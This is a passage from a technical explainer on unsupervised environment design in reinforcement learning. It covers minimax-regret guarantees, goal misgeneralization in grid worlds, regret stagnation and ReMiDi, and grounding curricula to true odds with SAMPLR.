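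In Craftax, outcomes are not simply success or failure, so the researchers generalized learnability. Their score is the standard deviation of a student's returns on a level, reduced for levels whose average return is far from the buffer's average. With this score, NCC outperformed PLR with MaxMC. SFL with the same score did about as well as NCC, so the score probably accounts for most of the gain.

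The fixed buffer that worked best in Craftax satisfies one condition of the theorem. It suits Craftax because the test levels come from the same generator as the buffer's levels. Where useful levels are rare, a fixed random sample would miss most of them.

### Solving the game over what has been found

Another way to avoid cycling is to keep old students and calculate the equilibrium directly. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) does this with levels and policies that a language model writes as Python programs. In each round, the model writes several new versions of the latest policy, and the algorithm keeps the one that does best on the latest level. It then tests every policy on every level so far, for 100 episodes each, and finds the mixture of policies with the highest worst-case success rate. Next, the model generates new levels, and the algorithm adds the one on which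 this mixture does worst.

The result is an equilibrium of the game over the collected policies and levels. Given one policy that always goes left and another that always goes right, the method would immediately find the even mix for the T-shaped mazes. Sygkounas and colleagues report that calculating the mixture is essential to prevent forgetting, and that methods keeping only the latest policy lose the ability to solve earlier levels.

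Writing levels as programs also loosens the limits of a fixed parameter list. But the payoff is success rate rather than regret, so an unsolvable level would be optimal for this teacher. The maze experiments need hand-written rules to check that each level is feasible. As with robust PLR, the guarantee covers only the levels found so far.

Testing every pair would also take a lot of compute for a large buffer. With 4,000 levels and 100 saved students, running 100 episodes per pair would take 40 million episodes, about 40 times the earlier estimate of one million for a whole training run.

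### A flat learning curve is not an equilibrium

In practice, training stops after a fixed number of steps, and often the only sign that it has converged is that returns have levelled off. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* shows why this is weak evidence. In the largest Kinetix tasks, PLR kept giving high priority to levels that the student rarely solved and was not improving on, but it would also do this at an equilibrium where the remaining regret is irreducible.

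The students had not reached their limit when their performance plateaued. Restricting the size of the network's weights and changing how it learned to predict rewards raised solve rates and returns in small, medium and large tasks, with the same curator's rule and number of environment steps. The changes also improved performance under SFL and ACCEL. These results suggest that the plateau came partly from a failure to learn. However, the changed students earned different scores, so the curator also replayed different levels, and the experiment does not measure how far the original students fell short on their own training levels.

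To estimate the student's shortfall, a designer can freeze the replay probabilities and train a copy of the student further. The average return the copy gains on those levels is a lower bound on the shortfall. To estimate the teacher's, the designer can freeze the student and search for levels where its regret is higher than its average in training. The excess is again a lower bound. A gain in either test shows that training has not converged, but if neither test finds one, a better learner or a longer search still might.

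## What a minimax-regret policy promises and where the promise is empty

Suppose neither test finds a gain because the student has a minimax-regret policy for Θ. The policy's regret is then at most R* on every level. But whether low regret means the student reaches the goal depends on the rewards, R* and what the student can observe.

### When low regret means success

Dennis and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a minimax-regret policy solves every solvable level. Every outcome must be either a success, with a return between S_min and S_max, or a failure, with a return between F_min and F_max. The gap between the worst success and the best failure must be wider than the spread within either group:

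max(S_max − S_min, F_max − F_min) < S_min − F_max.

There must also be a single policy that succeeds wherever success is possible.

The proof starts with a policy that succeeds on every solvable level. Its regret on those levels is at most S_max − S_min. On an unsolvable level every policy fails, so its regret is at most F_max − F_min. Both limits are smaller than the gap, S_min − F_max. A policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret at least as large as the gap, so it cannot have the lowest worst-case regret.

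This argument assumes that a policy either succeeds or fails on a level, so it doesn't cover students that randomize. In the earlier example from Dennis and colleagues, the steady policy always earns 75, while the specialists earn either 100 or 0. If 75 counts as a success, the conditions hold, with a gap of 75 and a spread of 25. Yet the random mix of specialists has lower worst-case regret than the steady policy (20 against 25), and it fails in a fifth of its episodes on every level.

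A weaker result, which is not in the paper, does cover such students. Suppose the level is deterministic and its best possible return is m. Each failure costs the student at least m − F_max, and no success can make up for it, because none pays more than m. Hence

failure rate ≤ R* / (m − F_max).

In the example, this limit is 20/100, exactly the failure rate of the random mix.

### The maze reward fails the test

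Under the maze reward, 1 − 0.9 × M/T, a success earns a reward between 0.1 and almost 1, and a failure receives 0. The spread among successes is about 0.9, but the gap between the worst success and a failure is only 0.1, so the theorem does not apply. Even if every success earned 1, discounting would keep the theorem from applying. With a discount factor of 0.995, a reward of 1 at step 250 is worth 0.29, which leaves a spread of about 0.71 and a gap of 0.29.

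An invented example shows that a minimax-regret student can fail under the maze reward. Two mazes look identical at the start, and the student has 250 steps to reach the goal. In the near maze, the goal is 25 steps to the left, and the corridor on the right reaches a dead end after 85 steps. In the far maze, the goal is 220 steps to the right. The table ignores turns and discounting.

| Policy | Near maze | Regret | Far maze | Regret |
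|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try left first | Goal in 25 steps, return 0.91 | 0 | Out of time, return 0 | 0.21 |
| Try right first | Goal in 195 steps, return 0.30 | 0.61 | Goal in 220 steps, return 0.21 | 0 |

Trying right first solves both mazes, but trying left first has the lower worst-case regret. A student that can randomize minimizes its worst-case regret by trying left first about 75% of the time, which lowers it to about 0.155. That student fails in the far maze three times out of four.

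The limit on the failure rate gives the same figure, since 0.155/0.208 is about 75%. In a maze where the shortest route takes 50 steps and earns a reward of 0.82, the same R* would allow at most 19% of episodes to fail. With this reward, the minimax-regret guarantee therefore weakens as the shortest route gets longer.

A smaller bonus for speed helps. If 0.4 replaces 0.9 in the formula, successes are worth between 0.6 and 1 before discounting, and the conditions hold. Trying right first then has a worst-case regret of 0.27, compared with 0.65 for trying left first. The best random mix still fails in the far maze about 30% of the time. The problem disappears only if all successes have the same value and all failures have the same value. A policy that solves every solvable level then has no regret anywhere, so R* is zero and every minimax-regret policy must solve them all.

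It is also unclear whether any one policy can solve every solvable maze within 250 steps. The student has a limited view, so it may have to explore several dead ends before it finds the goal.

### A wrong goal that usually works

A very capable student can still pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse is rewarded for finding cheese, and the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner of its training mazes. The mouse may learn to run to the corner instead of looking for cheese. This is called goal misgeneralization, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines whether training for minimax regret prevents it.

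The paper compares a true goal (reach the cheese) with a proxy goal (reach the corner). A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A level is distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a small share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels.

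The theorem about average return assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1. If α is at most some tolerance ε, there is a policy that comes within ε of the best average return in training, but in deployment fully pursues the proxy goal and loses more than βC. For example, let α and ε be 0.001, β be 0.9 and C be 0.8. The policy loses nothing on 99.9% of its training levels and at most 1 on the rest, so its average loss in training is at most 0.001. In deployment, it loses more than 0.72. The theorem doesn't prove that training will find such a policy.

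The theorem about regret guarantees that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, R*, also has a true return in deployment within ε of the best possible. In this setting the student sees the whole level, so one policy can be optimal on every level and R* is zero. A policy within ε of R* therefore has a regret of at most ε on every level, and so at most ε on average over any mixture of levels. Because the student sees everything, its average return is then within ε of the best possible.

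The theorems use the same ε for very different requirements. In the example, running to the corner gets within 0.001 of the best average return, but its worst-case regret may be close to 1. To reduce worst-case regret to 0.001, training has to find the rare mazes where the cheese is elsewhere and teach the student to solve them. The theorem about regret assumes that training has already done this.

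The researchers also assume that the reward for the true goal is reliable on distinguishing levels. If the designer's reward is wrong on those unusual levels, a regret-maximizing teacher will train the student on the mistake.

### How well real teachers corrected the goal

The experiments used three grid worlds in which the student could see the whole level. The last column shows the approximate share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed before students pursued the true goal.

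| Environment | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | 10% |

Opening a chest uses up a key. Collecting every key is sensible when keys are scarce, but it wastes time when there are ten keys and three chests. Below these shares, students trained with domain randomization did well on non-distinguishing levels and earned high proxy returns on distinguishing levels, so they had learned to navigate but were pursuing the wrong goal.

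The researchers compared domain randomization with robust PLR and ACCEL when distinguishing levels made up from 0.001% to 10% of the generated levels. Each curator scored a level by subtracting the student's current average return from either its highest return so far on that level or the true best return, found by graph search. In most cases, the curators replayed distinguishing levels far more often than the generator produced them. In the corner mazes, every version of robust PLR and ACCEL taught the student the true goal at a share of 1%, where domain randomization failed.

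ACCEL with the true best return prevented misgeneralization in all three environments at every positive share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000. Robust PLR with the estimated score was the least reliable of the curators. It can replay a distinguishing level only after the generator produces one, while ACCEL can fill its buffer with edited copies of a single distinguishing level. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. In a further experiment where they could, ACCEL was able to prevent misgeneralization even when the generator produced no distinguishing levels.

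ACCEL with the estimated score did worse than domain randomization on the keys and chests task. A student rarely gets a high return by chance on a level with only three chests, so the highest return so far was a poor estimate of the best possible return. The score was therefore too low on the levels that would have exposed the wrong goal. These results are good evidence that regret can correct a wrong goal, but the correction depended on finding the right levels and scoring them well.

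Partial observation weakens the theorem. Let L be the lowest average regret that any policy could have on the deployment levels. If a student's worst-case regret is within ε of R*, its average return on those levels can be up to R* + ε − L below that of the best single policy. Suppose L is zero in the cheese mazes, but Θ also contains levels that raise R* to 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner has a regret of at most 1 in the cheese mazes, so if it does as well as possible on the other levels, it is a minimax-regret student even though it pursues the wrong goal.

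### When two levels take over the training

The T-shaped mazes can have this effect. In the version by Beukman and colleagues, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and missing it earns −1. The student's best policy is still to turn left half the time, which now gives it an expected return of 0 and a regret of 1 in both mazes.

Suppose the teacher can also choose ordinary mazes that pay at most 0.9 for success and 0 for failure. Regret in an ordinary maze cannot exceed 0.9, even for a student that never finds the goal. A regret-maximizing teacher will therefore choose each of the two T-shaped mazes half the time. The student has no better response to those two mazes, so the teacher and student are in equilibrium. R* is 1, and a student that fails in every ordinary maze and one that solves them all are both minimax-regret students.

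Minimax regret doesn't distinguish between policies with the same worst-case regret. Once training reaches one of these policies, the teacher's objective doesn't reward offering levels on which the student could still improve. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

Stagnation also weakens the argument for robust PLR. The earlier bound of R*/p showed that removing the updates on fresh levels can improve the equilibrium guarantee only when R* is above zero, which happens when some regret is irreducible. But in this example, those updates would be useful. Suppose the generator produces both T-shaped mazes equally often, along with ordinary mazes. In any equilibrium of ordinary PLR, the student must do as well as it can on the ordinary mazes, because it can tell them apart from the T-shaped ones. Its worst-case regret can still be 1, so it learns to solve ordinary mazes without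 weakening the guarantee.

The size of the rewards also matters. If missing the goal in a T-shaped maze gave a reward of 0 instead of −1, the irreducible regret would be 0.5. The teacher would then have to offer ordinary mazes until regret on them fell to 0.5. The best behaviour in each maze would be the same, but the student would get much more useful practice.

### Refining the policy

Beukman and colleagues address this by solving a series of games. The first is the usual one between the student and a regret-maximizing teacher. They then fix the student's behaviour in every situation it can meet on the levels the teacher used, and remove those levels from the teacher's choices. The student and a new teacher play for minimax regret on the levels that are left, and the process repeats until there are none. They call the final policy Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, or BLP.

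In the example, the first game fixes the student's behavior in the T-shaped mazes. In the second game, the teacher can choose only ordinary mazes, so the student has to learn to solve them. The student's regret in the T-shaped mazes stays at 1.

Beukman and colleagues prove that each round leaves the student's regret on earlier levels unchanged and never raises its highest regret on the remaining levels. The final policy therefore still has the lowest possible worst-case regret over Θ. They also show that in every situation the policy can reach, its actions are optimal for some belief about the level, updated by Bayes' rule.

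The order of the rounds can limit what the student achieves later. If an ordinary maze looks like a T-shaped one for the first few steps, the student has to keep its earlier behavior during those steps, even if different first moves would be better. BLP finds the lowest worst-case regret possible on the remaining levels under this restriction, which may be higher than the lowest possible without it.

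Minimizing worst-case regret afresh in every situation can increase regret over the whole game, as Beukman and colleagues show with a bet. The student has to bet 100 dollars on whether it is in level A or level B, after a hint that is right 99% of the time. Following the hint earns 98 dollars on average in either level, a regret of 2. But after the hint arrives, both levels are still possible, and a wrong bet has a regret of 200 in either. A student that minimizes its worst-case regret at that point ignores the hint and tosses a coin, which raises its regret over the whole game from 2 to 100.

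### ReMiDi in practice

ReMiDi, short for Refining Minimax Regret Distributions, approximates this series of games with several level buffers.

1. The student trains with robust PLR and the first buffer for a fixed period.
2. The algorithm starts a new buffer. When the student tries a fresh level, the algorithm repeats its actions in every level of the earlier buffers and compares the observations.
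3. If the observations match one of those levels throughout, the algorithm discards the fresh level. Otherwise, the level can enter the new buffer if its regret is high enough.
4. On replayed levels, the student learns only from the parts of an episode that it can distinguish from the earlier levels.
5. After another fixed period, the algorithm moves on to the next buffer.

In theory, there could be as many rounds as levels. In the maze experiments, Beukman and colleagues used four buffers of 256 levels each. They trained a single network throughout, so a later update might still change its behaviour on earlier levels.

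Their simplest test had six levels, each a single choice between two actions. When each level had its own observation, ordinary minimax-regret training found the best action in every level. They then paired the levels and gave both levels in a pair the same observation. From the published rewards, the lowest possible worst-case regret is 1 in one pair and 0.175 in each of the others, so a student can have regret of up to 1 in the other two pairs and still satisfy minimax regret. The ordinary teacher soon offered only the pair with the highest regret, and the student stopped improving on the rest. ReMiDi reached the lowest regret on all three pairs.

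For the maze test, half of the fresh levels were T-shaped. Robust PLR trained its students almost entirely on these, and they solved fewer ordinary test mazes than ReMiDi's students did. In another test, a blindfold blanked out everything the student saw in half of the fresh mazes. Robust PLR again concentrated on the levels with irreducible regret, but its students still solved many normal test mazes, so practice without sight had some use.

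The lever game has the starkest result. The student chooses one of 64 levers, only one of which is correct. On some levels it can see which lever is correct, and the reward is 1 for a right choice and −1 for a wrong one. On the others it has to guess, and the rewards are 10 and −10. When the answer was hidden, students trained with either method guessed correctly about one time in 64. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi students were always right, while robust PLR students failed because they had almost never practised using it.

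The larger stakes ensure that training concentrates on hidden levels. Even the best guessing strategy has a regret of about 19.7 on them, compared with at most 2 on levels where the answer is visible. But the guarantee would be weak even with equal stakes. If every level paid 1 or −1, hidden levels would have an irreducible regret of 2 × 63/64, or about 1.97. A student that is right with probability q on visible levels has a regret of 2(1 − q) on them. It would therefore meet the minimax-regret standard as long as q was at least 1/64, which it could achieve by ignoring the answer and guessing every time.

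The robotics test used four simulated bodies. On some levels, the robot had to walk forward while disturbances altered its actions. On the others, it had to guess an action's correct value, which it could not observe, for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. Afterwards, Beukman and colleagues measured how well the robots walked without disturbances. The figures are mean returns over ten runs.

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
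|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Teacher that minimizes return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

These experiments show that stagnation can severely hurt a student's performance, but they were designed to produce stagnation. ReMiDi also used unusually good information, since it could check exactly which levels were indistinguishable and, in the mazes, compute the true regret. The comparisons did not include ordinary PLR, which keeps training on new levels.

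Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that irreducible regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They suggest that this is because one policy can often do well on all the levels, and because imperfect regret scores make the problem less severe. The second explanation is doubtful for the T-shaped mazes. If the student correctly predicts a return of 0 there, MaxMC equals the true regret of 1 once the student has guessed right. PVL averages 0.5, whereas in an ordinary maze, for a student that accurately predicts its success rate, it averages at most 0.225. Both scores would therefore still favour the T-shaped mazes. The first explanation is more convincing, and it implies that stagnation may become more common in environments that hide more from the student.

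### Hidden facts with known odds

Minimax regret does not depend on how common each level is. This is reasonable when nobody knows, but a designer often has a good idea of how common a hidden condition is in the real world. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) describes what goes wrong when a teacher ignores those odds. A self-driving car trained mostly on roads with invisible ice may learn to drive too slowly in fine weather, while one trained on too little ice may drive too fast.

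The distortion comes from the student's beliefs. After a history τ of observations and actions, the value of a policy is an average over the levels the student might be in:

V(π | τ) = Σ_θ P(θ | τ) V(π | τ, θ), where P(θ | τ) ∝ P(θ) P(τ | θ).

A curriculum changes P(θ), the frequency of each level. Jiang and colleagues call this change curriculum-induced covariate shift. It matters only when several levels fit the history and call for different actions.

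One of their tests ends with a choice between an apple and a banana. The apple is correct on 70% of levels and gives a reward of 3, while the banana is correct on the other 30% and gives a reward of 10. The student never sees which is correct. Always choosing the banana gives an average reward of 3.0, compared with 2.1 for always choosing the apple.

The same payoffs determine the minimax-regret policy. A student that chooses the banana with probability b has a regret of 3b when the apple is correct and 10(1 − b) when the banana is. The larger of these is lowest at b = 10/13, where both are about 2.31. This policy earns 2.79 on average, slightly less than always choosing the banana. If the apple were correct 90% of the time, the minimax-regret policy would be the same but would earn only 1.39 on average, while always choosing the apple would earn 2.7.

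In the experiment, the student had to cross up to eight rooms and kick open locked doors to reach the fruit. Robust PLR did worst, and its curriculum kept switching which fruit was usually correct. Domain randomization levelled off at a return of about 1.0 because it struggled with the longer routes. The best method was robust PLR with what Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding, in which the curator controls the rooms but the correct fruit is always drawn from the true odds.

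### Training on what would usually happen next

Naive grounding works in the fruit example because the hidden fact affects only the final reward. On an icy road, the student needs to practice recovering from skids, and a teacher that has to follow the true odds of ice can't provide much of that practice. SAMPLR, or Sample-Matched PLR, lets the curator choose icy roads but corrects what the student learns from them. Each step on a replayed level works as follows.

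1. The student chooses an action from what it has observed on the real level.
2. The algorithm uses the true odds and the student's history to calculate how likely each hidden condition is.
3. It draws a possible current state from those probabilities and simulates the student's action there.
4. The student learns from the simulated reward and next state, which the researchers call a fictitious transition.

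The curator thus decides which situations the student experiences, while the true odds decide which outcomes it learns to expect.

In the racing version, some track tiles have invisible ice, on which the car can't brake or accelerate. The share of icy tiles varies from track to track and averages about 6%. Suppose the curator picks a track that is 60% ice. At the start, the student learns as if 6% of the tiles ahead were icy. After ten tiles, six of them icy, the expected share rises to 7/26, or about 27%. The student therefore learns to be careful after hitting ice, but not to assume ice everywhere.

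Jiang and colleagues trained each method for 5 million steps and tested it on Formula One circuits. The table gives mean returns over ten runs. The second column gives the chance that a random training track has more ice than the test, calculated from the paper's distribution.

| Ice on the test circuits | Chance of more ice in training | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
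|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True odds | – | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 3.5% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 1 in 2,100 | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | 1 in 900,000 | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | 1 in 30 billion | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did as well as naive grounding under the true odds of ice and better on icier tracks. Its advantage over the other methods was statistically significant at 40% ice and above. Letting the curator choose icy tracks therefore helped, and the correction kept the student from becoming too cautious.

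Robust PLR had the lowest mean in every row. This reverses the 2021 racing results of Jiang and colleagues, where it clearly beat domain randomization, although its deficit here under the true odds is only about 1.2 standard errors. The curator gave its students less ice than random sampling did, so it did not make them too pessimistic by overusing ice. The researchers suggest that ice-free tracks allow higher returns and therefore larger regret.

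SAMPLR is designed for a different standard from ordinary minimax regret. A student that always chooses the banana chooses optimally under the true odds, but its worst-case regret is 3, above the minimum of 2.31. Jiang and colleagues instead prove robust ε-Bayes optimality, which requires the student's decisions to be within ε of the best possible under the true odds in the situations that arise on each level, including rare levels. Training on randomly drawn levels ensures this only on average, so the student may still decide badly in rare situations.

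The proof relies on the curator finding the levels where the student falls furthest short of a policy that makes the best use of the true odds. Ordinary regret instead compares the student with a policy that already knows the hidden facts. In the T-shaped mazes, a student that guesses does as well as possible if the goal is equally likely to be on either side. Its ordinary regret is still 1, so a teacher that used ordinary regret could keep choosing those mazes and never reach the levels where the student decides badly. Beukman and colleagues raise the related objection that SAMPLR assumes the curriculum includes every level that can occur under the true odds, but a regret-maximizing teacher may put all its probability on levels with irreducible regret.

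SAMPLR also requires the true odds of the hidden facts and a simulator that can restart from any chosen state. In the racing test, a second copy of the simulator served as a perfect model, and the algorithm calculated the probability of ice exactly. Jiang and colleagues suggest learning the odds or the model from data when they are unavailable, but they did not test how errors in either would affect the student.
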